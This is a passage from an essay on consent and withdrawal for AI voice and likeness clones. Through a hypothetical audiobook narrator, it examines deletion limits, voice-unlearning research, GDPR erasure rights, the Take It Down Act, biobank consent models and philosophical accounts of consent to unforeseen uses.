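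The case against seems right that the customer has no excuse, however many warnings Ana read. But the company's duty was to take reasonable care, and she can accept whatever risk remains after it has done so, provided it told her about that risk. Dewhirst can't have accepted the risk of propaganda if Synthesia assured him that nobody would misuse his likeness. Reasonable care also requires the company to learn from misuse. The first political video to exploit an unknown gap may be bad luck, but the company is negligent if a tenth gets through the same way. Even if Ana accepted that a recording might get through, she didn't thereby agree that it should stay online.

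Notopoulos's case is harder because she had chosen the "Everyone" setting, and OpenAI's filters didn't treat the video as a violation. Willison sensibly advises people to know about this risk before they let strangers use their image. But OpenAI said that it blocked sexual material, so Notopoulos could reasonably take the setting to mean that everyone could use her face for videos that weren't sexual, and the stranger had every reason to know this. She had accepted looking ridiculous, and probably some bad taste, but he couldn't reasonably believe that she had agreed to be used for his fetish. Her complaint against OpenAI is weaker, though it would have been weaker still if the app had described the likely uses beside the setting.

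Contracts often specify who pays without addressing any of this. Under ElevenLabs' cap on claims, for example, Ana would bear nearly all the cost of a failure that only the company can prevent. She could instead ask for $50 for every barred recording that gets through. With the filter described above, she would receive about $1,340 a year, more than her fee. The company would probably either refuse or pay for a better filter.

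## Withdrawing permission after copies have spread

A payment for each barred recording wouldn't help Ana if she had changed her mind. Suppose eight months into her licence, she finds that publishers who used to hire her now rent her clone, and she tells the company to stop. Most trial participants know they can withdraw, but a right to withdraw from a voice licence helps only to the extent that someone can undo what the licence allowed.

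Withdrawing permission doesn't make earlier uses wrong. If Ana let a publisher use a clone of her voice for a gardening audiobook in March, then withdrew permission in October, the publisher still did nothing wrong by making the audiobook. It is less clear what should happen to the clone and to the recordings people have already made with it.

### What somebody can undo

The table gives rough times for people who cooperate.

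| What exists | What withdrawal can undo | Who must act, and how fast | How Ana would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability to make new speech | All of it | The company, within minutes | She or a customer tries to use the clone |
| Her stored recordings and speaker embedding | The company's copies, including backups | The company, within days or weeks | She has to take the company's word |
| A model fine-tuned on her voice | All of it, unless the files have leaked | The company, within days | She has to take the company's word |
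| Recordings on the company's servers | All of them | The company, within a day | Links stop working, though hidden copies could remain |
| Recordings that customers have downloaded | Whatever the licence makes customers delete | Each customer, within weeks | She can search shops, but not customers' computers |
| Copies posted on other sites | The ones somebody finds and the site agrees to remove | Each site, in anything from two days to never | She has to keep searching |
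| Other models trained on the recordings | Almost nothing | Whoever trained them, if they are willing to start again | She probably wouldn't |

Ana can't check most of the deletions herself. *Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026), a law journal article on replicas that consumers make of themselves, explains that when a platform offers deletion, it typically deletes the replica tied to one account. Ana may never learn whether her recordings were also used to train other models. She could sue to see the company's records, but she would usually have to defeat a request to dismiss the case first, and without the records she may struggle to show that the company kept anything.

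A licence can reduce this problem by requiring the company to list every file it holds of Ana's voice, delete them all by a fixed date and confirm the deletion in writing. She would still be relying on the company's honesty, but a false confirmation would give her clear grounds to sue.

### What providers promise

If Ana deleted her clone from ElevenLabs, customers would lose access to it once any notice period ended, but the company would keep its permanent licence to her recordings and voice.

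According to Binker Cosen's summary of its customer terms, Synthesia commits to deleting custom avatars when the account is deleted, subject to legal limits. This suits a business that is leaving Synthesia but is little use to a safety trainer whose employer ordered her avatar. The account belongs to the employer, so she would have to persuade her manager to act.

On YouTube, people control the avatars made of them, but deleting an avatar leaves existing videos up. Opting out of Muse Image likewise left existing pictures up. OpenAI's Sora let people delete other users' videos of them, but only inside the app, which no longer exists.

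Binker Cosen also describes platforms where people can withdraw any permission they gave to train on their data only by giving up their replica and leaving altogether. Someone who has lost her speech and talks through her clone can't realistically leave, so she can't withdraw the training permission.

### Deleting a voice and blocking a voice

The company can delete an instant clone of Ana's voice or a model fine-tuned on it. If the company also used her recordings to train the general model that serves all its customers, removing her influence from that model is difficult. This process is called machine unlearning.

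Retraining a model from scratch without a person's recordings is the obvious way to remove her voice, but it may not stop the model from copying her. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, tried this for ten speakers on VoiceBox, a model that copies a voice from a three-second sample. Its copies scored 0.708 for similarity to the real voices before retraining and 0.687 afterwards. The retrained model could still copy the ten speakers from a short sample, as it could any stranger.

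Ana might therefore want the company to remove what its model learned from her, or she might want the model to stop imitating her. Retraining the model without her recordings achieves the first but does almost nothing to stop the imitation.

Kim and colleagues then developed a method for stopping the imitation. They kept the original model as a "teacher" and trained a copy of it. When the teacher has no voice sample, it reads a text in a random voice. They trained the copy to reproduce this random-voice reading when it received a sample from one of the ten speakers, and to imitate anyone else's voice as usual.

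The similarity score for the ten speakers' voices fell from 0.708 to 0.169, about the score for two different real people. Listeners' average similarity rating also fell, from 4.44 to 1.28. The model still copied other voices nearly as well as before. The method also worked on a person whose recordings weren't in the training data, which matters because most people who object to cloning won't be in that data.

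Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) got much weaker results from the same method in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*. Applying it to a model called F5-TTS took 430 hours, or about 18 days, on two graphics processors. Similarity for the forgotten speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, and copies of everyone else got noticeably worse. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they may not have tuned this one as carefully as its inventors did. Still, a company that needed 18 days for each batch of withdrawals would always have more waiting.

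Their own method works while the model is generating speech and leaves the model itself unchanged. It compares the model's internal calculations for Ana's voice with the average for thirty other speakers and removes most of what is distinctive about hers. It needs one sample of her voice and no training. Similarity to the speaker's voice fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for people in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for people outside it, so some resemblance probably remained.

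Blocking gets harder as more people ask for it. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) modified a model to suppress 1, 15 or 100 speakers. With one speaker suppressed, a random copy of a permitted speaker was closer to the original voice than a random copy of a suppressed speaker 95 percent of the time. That fell to 77 percent with 15 suppressed speakers and 64 percent with 100, where chance would give 50 percent. A popular service could easily receive more than 100 requests.

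They also tried simply checking each voice sample against a list of forgotten speakers and substituting another voice if it matched. With perfect knowledge of who was speaking, this distinguished forgotten speakers from permitted ones about 90 percent of the time, even with 100 people on the list. With ordinary voice-matching software at its default setting, it did no better than chance, apparently because the software mistook most permitted speakers for people on the list. A provider that wants to block Ana's voice therefore has to recognise her reliably, as does one that wants to check her consent.

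The experiments leave several problems unsolved:

- To block Ana, the provider has to keep a sample or numerical description of her voice. If it deletes everything, it can't recognise her when a stranger uploads one of her audiobooks.
- A block may also catch people who sound like her. Kim and colleagues raise this problem without offering a solution. Ana's sister might find that she can't clone her own voice.
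- No block reaches a model that people have already downloaded. They can keep using the old version, or remove a filter that runs outside the model.
- Low similarity scores show that the model no longer imitates her in the tests somebody ran. They don't prove that it has kept nothing it learned from her.

Customers may also have trained other kinds of software on Ana's audiobooks, such as a dictation program. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) reports that no study has yet shown how to remove one speaker's traces from such a program while keeping its ability to transcribe that speaker. Retraining the program without her recordings would work, but Ana would first have to find out that a customer had used them.

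### Withdrawal under European law

Ana would have a stronger position if she lived in Dublin. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies based in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data under the regulation.

Article 7 of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. A company that accepted consent through a ticked box couldn't require a registered letter to withdraw it. Under the same article, withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

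Article 17 then requires the company to erase her data without undue delay if it has no other legal ground for keeping it. The company normally has a month to respond to her request, with up to two more months for complicated cases. If it has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing the data that she wants links and copies erased.

Article 19 may help Ana most. The company must tell everyone it gave her data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and it must tell her who they are if she asks. She could then get a list of the publishers that hold her recordings, which she would otherwise have to negotiate for. A company that rents only to publishers whose identities it has checked could hardly claim that notifying them was impossible.

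But the company can avoid much of this by choosing a different legal ground. It might argue that it relies on needing Ana's data for their contract, rather than on her consent in the regulation's sense. The right to withdraw consent wouldn't then apply, and the company could refuse to erase the data until it no longer needed them for the contract. Companies sometimes ask people to tick a box that looks like consent when their privacy notice relies on another ground, so Ana should ask which ground the company is using before she signs.

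The publishers need their own legal ground for keeping the audiobooks, and the right to erasure has an exception for freedom of expression. Listeners who bought a copy for themselves are exempt because their use is purely personal. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, concluded in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators would therefore have to decide case by case whether Ana's erasure request applied to the model itself.

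### Removing intimate images in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, but the Take It Down Act of 2025 provides a fast way to remove intimate images and videos published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones. Under the text in AGORA's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), that person sends the site a signed request that identifies the image, states that it isn't consensual and gives their contact details. The site then has 48 hours to remove it and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

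The FTC (2026) began enforcing this duty on 19 May, a week after its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. It also opened a website for complaints about platforms, then warned 12 "nudify" websites, which offer to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. A violation can cost a company up to $53,088 (JURIST, 2026). In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) urged people to complain if a platform hadn't acted after 48 hours.

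The FTC advises platforms to give each removal request a tracking number and tell the person who made it what happened, so they don't have to keep checking. It also suggests that platforms convert removed images into hashes (short codes computed from a file) and share them with StopNCII.org, which helps other platforms block the same images. Sharing hashes is one of the few ways to remove an image from several sites without finding every copy by hand.

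The Act wouldn't help Ana, because it covers only visual material. It wouldn't have helped Katie Notopoulos either, since the video that made her look pregnant showed no nudity or sexual conduct. A fake must also be indistinguishable from a real image to a reasonable viewer, so a crude one may fall outside the Act. A cropped copy of a video may no longer count as identical.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers a change of mind. The removal procedure is for images published without consent, so a woman who agreed to publish an intimate video of her replica and regretted it a year later might not qualify. She is better off if she agreed only to the video's creation, because under the Act's criminal provisions that doesn't establish consent to publication. Platforms also have a reason to remove doubtful images, since the Act protects them when they do so in good faith.

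### How much of Ana's voice disappears

Suppose publishers have used Ana's clone for 40 books of 20 chapters each. The company's servers hold 4,000 recordings, because most chapters took several attempts. The publishers hold 800 finished chapters, 600 in 30 books already on sale and 200 in ten books that aren't out yet. Strangers have posted 1,000 pirated copies of chapters on other sites, and a software company has collected 200 more to train a model.

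When Ana withdraws, the company deletes everything on its servers. Her licence lets finished audiobooks stay on sale for seven years, but the publishers agree to drop the ten unreleased books. Their lawyers get 300 of the pirated copies taken down, but nobody knows about the software company.

| Where the recordings are | Before | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's servers | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
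| Publishers, books on sale | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Publishers, unreleased books | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Pirated copies on other sites | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| The software company's training data | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 |

Three quarters of the recordings disappear, but these include drafts and unreleased books that the public never heard. Of the 1,600 recordings that anyone could listen to, only 300 disappear, about 19 percent. The company can truthfully tell Ana that it has deleted everything it had, but little will have changed for her listeners.

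Withdrawal does much more to prevent new recordings than to remove existing ones, so how soon Ana withdraws matters more than how thoroughly the company deletes. The publishers were making five books a month and the licence had four months left, so her withdrawal stops about 20 more books. It would stop far more if she had signed a permanent licence with a right to withdraw.

### What biobanks offer

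Biobanks, which store people's tissue samples and health data for research, face a similar problem because they can't take back results that scientists have already published. Many let volunteers choose how far to withdraw. UK Biobank's information leaflet described three levels of withdrawal, and a voice company could offer something similar.

| UK Biobank's level | What it does | A version for voice clones |
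|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Staff stop contacting the volunteer but go on using her samples and collecting her health records | The company stops sending Ana new titles to approve, and publishers finish the books she has already approved |
| No further access | Staff also stop collecting new information but keep using what they have | The company switches the clone off, and finished books stay on sale |
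| No further use | Staff stop supplying her data and samples to researchers and destroy the samples they can trace, but can't remove her data from completed analyses | The company also deletes her recordings, the clone and the drafts, and tells every publisher to delete unreleased work |

Levels like these would suit people who dislike only one part of an arrangement. Ana might be tired of approving titles, or might object to new books without wanting to affect the old ones. If she could only keep everything or delete everything, she might accept an arrangement she didn't want. UK Biobank also tells researchers which volunteers have withdrawn so that future analyses can exclude them, and a voice company could notify its publishers in the same way.

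The comparison is weaker for finished work. A volunteer's blood pressure is averaged with thousands of others, so nobody reading the study could identify her. Ana's audiobooks use her recognisable voice, so leaving them in circulation is worse for her. That is a reason for voice companies to offer a further level of withdrawal, at which publishers also take down finished books. In the example, this would remove another 600 recordings and raise the share of publicly available recordings removed from 19 to 56 percent.

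A company should also explain the levels before Ana signs. Telling her that she can "withdraw at any time" would be misleading if it meant only that the company would stop making new books.

### When somebody has built on the licence

Publishers would object to that further level. Suppose a small studio has spent $60,000 on a documentary narrated by Ana's clone, and she withdraws permission two weeks before the release, even though the studio asked for it, paid for it and kept to the terms. If narrators could cancel any licence at any time, few people would risk money on one, and narrators would earn less from the licences they sold.

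Ana agreed to twelve months, and withdrawing permission doesn't cancel what she owes for ending the agreement early. It would be reasonable for her to return $400 of her $1,200 fee for the four unused months, and perhaps to cover some of the studio's costs. A singer who walks out on a concert may owe the promoter money but can't be forced to perform. Likewise, the company shouldn't be able to keep making new speech with Ana's clone, even if she can't afford to pay what she owes.

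Finished work is different, because most people accept that actors can't recall a film they regret, partly because the actors knew what they were saying when they said it. The same argument applies to Ana if she approved the documentary or the book. It hardly applies to Adam Coy, who never saw the prophecies before his replica delivered them, or to Simon Lee, whose contract kept him from getting the health videos removed. Asking for approval protects users as well as the people copied, because it makes it harder for them to complain later about the finished work.

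Some products keep generating new speech after release. If a meditation app composes a new session in Ana's voice each morning, her clone will keep saying new things after she withdraws. However much the developer spent on the app, it should have to stop after a notice period long enough to find another voice, perhaps 60 days. The video game union's contract is more generous to employers, since it lets a game keep generating live speech even during a strike if that feature was already built in.

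A user who went beyond the licence has no claim to keep the result, because Ana never permitted it. That is hard on customers whom the provider misled. Two voice actors suing Lovo allege that the company misled its customers by promising them full commercial rights. Customers in that position should recover their losses from the provider, and the person copied shouldn't have to bear them.

For everything in between, the cost of replacing the voice is a good guide to whether Ana should be able to withdraw it. The bee documentary needs a new narration track, which another licensed clone could produce in an afternoon and an editor could fit in a few days. Replacing an actor's replica in forty scenes of a feature film might take months. A licence could therefore let Ana pull any finished work if she pays the cost of replacing her, up to a limit agreed in advance. Voice cloning keeps lowering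 that cost, so publishers will find it harder to argue that they need her voice.

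## Whether anyone can consent to uses nobody foresees

Withdrawal helps Ana with a use she has heard about and dislikes. But some uses raise an earlier question, which is whether she ever agreed to them, because neither she nor the company had thought of them when she signed. One argument says she can't have:

1. Consent covers only what a person understood when she gave it.
2. Nobody can understand a use that nobody has imagined yet.
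3. Therefore nobody's consent covers such a use.

If this argument works, it counts against careful licences as well as careless ones, because after Ana signs, customers will write almost everything her clone says.

Pistilli and Trevelin have recently argued that people can consent to an AI system's first use of their data but not, meaningfully, to its outputs. In medicine and research, they say, a person agrees to a particular procedure, carried out by people she can identify, for a limited time, and she can withdraw. They think generative AI undermines all of this. Their "scope problem" is that someone who lets a company sample her voice can't evaluate every sentence the company might later generate with it. Their "temporality problem" is that companies keep retraining and adjusting their models, so the uses drift away from the original agreement. Their "autonomy trap" is that a person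 exercises control over her voice by agreeing, but this creates something other people can use to shape how the world sees her.

### Each use or the kind of use

Philosophers dispute how much understanding consent requires. Even if it requires some, the first step of the argument is ambiguous, because it could mean that a person must understand each use or only what kind of use it is.

A person can consent to a use of her voice or face without understanding that particular use in advance. A woman who lends a friend her car for the weekend consents to his driving it, though she doesn't know which roads he will take. If Ana licenses an AI clone of her voice for nonfiction audiobooks in February, and biologists discover a beetle in June, her licence covers a book about the beetle. She couldn't have imagined that book, but it would be odd for her to say that she never agreed to it.

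If a person has to understand only the kind of use, the first step is plausible but the second is often false. Ana, for example, can understand that publishers will choose nonfiction books for her clone to read aloud. The argument seems to work only because "understood" changes meaning between the steps. The huge number of sentences a clone could say, which Pistilli and Trevelin stress, is a problem only if consent requires understanding each specific use.

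The argument does succeed against new kinds of use, and against descriptions so wide that they tell the person nothing. *The moral concerns of biobank donors* recounts how Arizona State University researchers collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe for diabetes research, with a consent designed to cover any "behavioral/medical" research. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, which conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the board that runs Arizona's public universities paid $700,000 to settle the dispute. Diabetes and schizophrenia are both medical topics, but the difference mattered a great deal to the people who gave the blood.

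So Ana needs to know the kind of use, its limits, and who decides unclear cases. The kind of use has to be described in enough detail to include whatever would change her answer. "Nonfiction audiobooks" is probably specific enough for her, but "commercial purposes" covers both the beetle book and the diet pill.

### What consent can and can't do

Even a long list wouldn't give Ana complete information. She consents to an act as it is described to her, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that every description leaves something out. A patient may agree to "a blood test" without agreeing to "a test for HIV", even if the laboratory does both with the same sample. O'Neill therefore calls wholly specific consent an illusion. In her view, consent procedures are meant to protect people from deception and coercion, so they should let people control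 how much information they get and withdraw their consent.

O'Neill developed the idea with Neil Manson in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). Pistilli and Trevelin cite the philosopher of technology Catherine Flick, who draws on that book to describe informed consent as a "waiver of normative expectations". People normally expect others not to cut them open, read their letters or copy their voices, and consent sets aside one of these expectations for a particular purpose while leaving the others in force.

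On this account, unforeseen uses remain forbidden. Ana set aside her expectation that nobody would copy her voice, but only for audiobooks, so she didn't have to predict other uses to exclude them. The account also explains why consent has limits. Consent can suspend a rule for one person's benefit, but somebody has to establish the rule first, and Ana can't suspend a rule that protects somebody else.

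### Requiring specific consent

Under the strictest position, consent covers only the uses described to the person, and the company must ask again about anything else. *‘It is an entrustment’*, a paper on genetic research in sub-Saharan Africa, defines specific consent in biobanking as forbidding any research that nobody foresaw when the donor agreed.

The best reason for this position is that nobody else knows what would trouble a particular person. A committee might have approved the Havasupai migration study as harmless. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* reports the related objection that donors who don't learn about each study may be unable to decide by their own values. People also change. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025) describes a healthy 25-year-old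 who lets researchers see all his future medical records. Those records might later include mental illness or a sexually transmitted infection, and he might refuse if asked again.

But somebody has to decide when a use is new enough to require asking the person again. *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen* observes that research rarely divides into clearly separate pieces, so a biobank needs an independent review board whichever kind of consent it uses. Uses of a clone are also hard to separate, and they need independent review for the same reason. If Ana licensed audiobooks, a publisher may think that a version with quizzes between the chapters is still an audiobook, while Ana may not, and requiring specific consent doesn't settle that disagreement.

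### Broad consent with oversight

Broad consent means agreeing to an open range of future uses, within stated limits and under continuing oversight. Blanket consent has no such limits or oversight. People easily confuse the two. *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach* interviewed people involved in Malaysian biobanks, who all said they used broad consent but mostly described something closer to blanket consent.

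The case for broad consent is that a donor can understand an institution even if she can't foresee its studies. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* argues that someone who knows a biobank's scope, aims and governance can judge its policy, and therefore the types of research it allows. An ethics committee then checks each new study. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes this as consent to governance rather than directly to research. The donor trusts a group, which should include some participants.

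The permission lapses if the biobank changes its aims or governance, according to *Legal & ethical compliance*. Similarly, the European Data Protection Board, quoted by Rothstein and colleagues, says researchers can't rely on broad consent to use health data for "any kind" of unspecified future research. They can rely on it for projects within a stated area, with extra safeguards.

What donors accept varies a lot from survey to survey:

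- In *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*, 39.0 percent of 5,086 people wanted a biobank to ask them about each project. Another 29.4 percent said it would depend on the project, and 17.7 percent wanted it to ask only once.
- *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, which is critical of broad consent, cites a 2016 American survey in which nearly 44 percent found blanket consent unacceptable and 38 percent thought it the worst policy on offer.
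- In a 2010 study from Iowa, described in *Lessons from HeLa Cells*, broad consent was the most popular choice. It won 54 percent of 48 people in focus groups and 41 percent of 751 people surveyed by telephone.
- Researchers, ethics committee members and others with a stake in the question preferred broad to specific consent in *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples*, which covers Malawi and South Africa.

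These results conflict less than they seem. The Iowa survey asked about leftover samples at a local university, and most respondents were white, female and well off. The American question was about blanket consent, which has fewer safeguards than broad consent. Even in Iowa, broad consent didn't win a majority of the telephone sample. Donors also have doubts about study-by-study consent, and De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016) surveyed Americans about both in *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*. The safest conclusion is that no single policy suits nearly everyone, so a biobank or voice company should offer a choice if it can. But surveys can't settle whether consent is valid, because even a popular policy can produce invalid consent.

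Voice companies mostly lack the safeguards that make broad consent work. No independent committee oversees ElevenLabs' permanent licence to use customers' voices to develop new products, so on this account the licence amounts to blanket consent. A company could create a panel of narrators and outsiders who don't depend on it for income, let them reject new kinds of use, and publish their decisions.

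Even with a good panel, Ana has more reason than a blood donor to keep the range of uses narrow. She is recognisable and has less to gain. Medical research may eventually help donors or their families, while a new use of her clone mostly helps whoever pays for it.

### Limits that no agreement can waive

Some people think the important question is what a person consented to, not how well she consented. The law professor Nancy Kim, in *Consentability* (2019), asks whether there are things people shouldn't be able to consent to, given how easily they make mistakes and come to regret them. According to Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024), she treats consent as a sliding scale that depends on context, and warns against using human weaknesses as an excuse to deprive people of authority over their lives. But she also asks whether an activity's harm to society outweighs its benefits.

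*The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2019) uses Nancy Kim's framework to argue that nobody can validly consent to face surveillance. The risks are too obscure for an individual to judge, and no individual can sign away everyone's interest in moving around unnoticed. The first reason applies fairly well to a permanent licence for any use of a replica, but the second applies less well, because a company that clones one person doesn't clone her neighbours.

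John Danaher and Sven Nyholm are more permissive. They propose consent plus four other conditions as enough to make a digital duplicate acceptable, and allow that some acceptable duplicates may not meet all of them. They also want consent to be continuing, so that the person can see the duplicate before release, withdraw at any time, and decide again if its form or use changes. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, including Nyholm, go further in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (2026). They start from harm and proportionality, and treat permission as a supporting value whose weight varies between, say, medicine and entertainment.

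Limits like these protect people who misjudge a deal, even if nobody reads the terms. Critics can call them paternalist, but the bigger problem here is that legislators can't foresee new uses any better than Ana can. A law that bans specific uses will miss new ones, just as Adam Coy's contract missed time travellers. Limits on duration, transfer or deception work better because they also apply to uses nobody foresaw. For example, the ten-year cap on licences in the NO FAKES bill would apply to a use invented in 2035.

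### Weak permission and strong duties

Solove, a privacy scholar, thinks that in most situations involving personal data, people can't give meaningful consent, and that laws make things worse by pretending they can. He proposes a middle category that he calls murky consent. It would give a company a limited and fragile licence, valid only if the company meets four duties:

1. It must ask in a way that suits the risk, without trickery.
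2. It must not use the data in ways that thwart people's reasonable expectations.
3. It must put their interests before its own.
4. It must not create an unreasonable risk of harm to them or to society.

The second duty deals directly with unforeseen uses. In Solove's example, a company adds a sentence about training AI to its privacy notice. Many people would accept the notice, but their acceptance wouldn't authorise that use if they wouldn't reasonably expect it. This rule would greatly help someone who uploads a selfie to an app that makes photographs talk, because she almost certainly won't read the app's privacy notice.

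He also warns that clearer consent can embolden companies. A provider that has Ana on video saying yes may feel entitled to do more with her likeness than a provider that has only a doubtful click. This is a danger with recorded consent statements, which are good evidence of who agreed but not of what they agreed to.

The proposal has drawbacks. Solove wants companies to be unsure what they may do so that they will be careful, but a publisher that has paid for a narrator needs to know whether it can sell the book. Protection based on reasonable expectations may also weaken over time. If most apps start reusing people's faces, a judge might decide that users should expect it. And as Solove says himself, the four duties will do little unless a regulator enforces them.

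The idea of murky consent seems to fit ordinary app users best. Ana's version of the licence names a purpose and includes an approval step, so it may well be one of the cases where Solove accepts that clear consent is possible. The duties could still apply to her company as a minimum without weakening her permission.

### Power of attorney

People already give open-ended permissions that almost nobody objects to. A person who signs a power of attorney, for example, authorises an agent to act for her, often over all her money. If the agent sells her house in a market that nobody predicted, the sale is valid even though she didn't foresee it.

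The table compares this permission with a perpetual licence to a voice company, like the one ElevenLabs takes, and with the licence Ana drafted.

| | Power of attorney | Perpetual licence | Ana's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides about a new situation | Somebody she chose because she trusts him | The company, or whoever it passes the licence to | Ana |
| Whose interests come first | Hers, by law | The company's | The company's, within narrow limits |
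| How it ends | She can revoke it while she has capacity | She can't end it | It expires after twelve months |
| How she can check | She can ask for records, and a court can remove a bad agent | She has to take the company's word | She sees the title and summary of each book |

Ana can leave the details open mainly because her agent owes her a duty of loyalty. He has to fill them in as she would want, and he is liable if he doesn't. Even then, the law usually bars him from some acts, such as voting for her or making her will.

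Ana's version of the licence is acceptable because it leaves the company very little to decide, even though it doesn't oblige anyone to be loyal to her. The perpetual licence gives wide discretion and requires no loyalty, so the comparison counts against it.

A company that rents out a clone of Ana's voice could accept a duty of loyalty to her and still make money from the clone. Literary agents earn commission on the rights they sell, yet they owe duties to their authors. An agent for voices might turn down a customer who would pay $50 but embarrass Ana. But the company earns money from its customers' use of the clone, and its other narrators compete with Ana for those customers. An independent agent, whose income rises only when hers does, would be easier to trust with an open-ended permission.

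### People who never agreed

A listener who believes that Ana has really tried the diet pill has a complaint of his own, however good her consent was.

Ren describes two disclosure laws that protect audiences to some extent. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark certain AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, and requires disclosure of deepfakes. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", but it defines these as digital humans who aren't recognisable as a real person. An advertisement with a recognisable replica of a real actor therefore doesn't need a notice under that law. Audiences have at least as much reason to want a notice for a replica as for an invented person, because people trust a face they know.

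In 2025 the family of Chris Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in Arizona, played an AI video of him at the killer's sentencing. In the video, his likeness forgave the killer in words his sister had written. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) argues that dying might have changed how Pelkey saw the world, and that no recordings could capture that change. So even if he had agreed to a replica while alive, it couldn't have shown what he would say about his own death. The paper proposes that replicas of the dead require an informed decision made in life, and that heirs control them rather than a commercial platform.

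A replica may use stories or photographs that belong to several people. Shi and DiFranzo found that 82 of the 93 services they audited gave little public information about consent or authority, and 77 gave little about deleting or exporting the material. They argue that authority over a replica is spread across several people and changes as the replica moves between them, so one permission at the start isn't enough.

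A relative can also be the audience for a duplicate. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of someone who sends a duplicate to chat with his spouse every evening because he is too busy. He has consented to the duplicate, but his spouse wanted him to listen.

Biega (2026) proposes collective consent for harms that fall on a whole group, with an assembly deciding for people whom a company can't practically ask one by one. An assembly of narrators could decide whether the companies they deal with may offer live telephone sales at all. Its approval could only be a second condition alongside Ana's own permission, since a majority of narrators has no right to license her voice.

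### Asking again

If new kinds of use need new consent, the simplest remedy is to ask for it. In one version, which biobank researchers call dynamic consent, donors decide case by case through a website or app. For medical records, Rothstein and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach in which access to future records ends after a set time, such as five years, unless the person renews it. If someone couldn't be found, researchers would keep the records they already had. A shorter article on Pistilli and Trevelin's work suggests involving people again when a system gains a new ability. It also describes how personal AI assistants might watch for new uses of people's data and alert them.

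When people are asked for consent too often, their answers mean little. Solove cites a 2008 estimate that an American would need about 201 hours a year to read the privacy notices they encountered. He also cites an experiment in which people with more privacy options felt more regret and were less satisfied with their choices. European websites ask visitors to accept cookies so often that most people click just to dismiss the request.

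Suppose Ana licenses her voice to ten companies, and each asks her about one new use a week:

10 × 52 × 5 minutes = 2,600 minutes ≈ 43 hours a year

She would be approving requests by reflex long before December. If the companies asked only when the kind of use, its limits or the person deciding had changed, each might ask three times a year:

10 × 3 × 5 minutes = 150 minutes = 2.5 hours a year

She could think about thirty requests properly. Asking less often does have a drawback, which Solove illustrates with Netflix. An American law used to require people's consent each time a company disclosed which video they had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress let people agree once for up to two years. The law professor William McGeveran argues that people who agree to everything at once are less likely to think about the one film they would rather keep private. Ana can guard against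 this by keeping the list of permitted purposes short enough to exclude anything embarrassing.

Software could handle some requests for consent. Solove doubts that it can weigh risks and benefits for people, but notes that a blanket refusal is easy to automate. Ana's assistant could turn down every telephone sales request and pass on only other requests she might accept. It shouldn't agree to a new kind of use on her behalf, and the company shouldn't treat her silence as consent.

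### A use Ana didn't foresee

Suppose that in November 2027 a chain of care homes notices that some residents with dementia grow calm when they hear audiobooks in Ana's cloned voice. The chain asks the company for a version that addresses residents by name and persuades them to drink water and take their tablets. Neither Ana nor the company foresaw this use when she signed.

Suppose too that she had signed the company's first draft, which allowed "audiobooks and other commercial purposes in any medium".

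| Position | Does her permission cover the care homes? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only specific consent counts | No, because the draft never described this use | Ana agrees to it |
| Broad consent under oversight | No, because nobody independent checks new uses, so the consent is blanket | A licence with a defined range and a panel that applies it |
| Limits nobody can waive | Perhaps, but her permission can't settle it | Protection for the residents, whatever Ana says |
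| Weak permission with duties | No, because an audiobook narrator wouldn't reasonably expect it | A real request to Ana, and evidence that the risk is reasonable |

None of the positions lets the company rely on the draft alone, which suggests that philosophical arguments about consent shouldn't delay anyone in removing such clauses.

The strict and broad views would differ more if Ana had signed a better licence, one that covered "reading aloud and similar services" and had an independent panel approve new kinds of use. On the strict view, the company would still have to ask her. On the broad view, the panel could decide, and it might reasonably approve a clone that reads bedtime stories in care homes. Persuading somebody to take medicine is much further from reading aloud, so a careful panel would probably send that request to Ana.

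The usual defence of broad consent, that asking everyone again is impractical, is also much weaker for a clone than for a biobank. A biobank may have half a million donors, some of whom are hard to reach, while the company only has to email Ana, who may gladly agree. So it seems right to let a broad permission cover new examples of a familiar kind of use, and to ask Ana about new kinds. If she has died, the company should follow any instructions she left about new kinds of use, and refuse them if she left none.

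Her consent still wouldn't be enough, because some residents might believe that a woman they know is in the room, and they may forget being told that the voice is artificial. Whoever is legally responsible for a resident's care would have to decide whether the comfort is worth the confusion. If a resident refuses a tablet offered through the clone, staff should accept the refusal as they would if a nurse had offered it.
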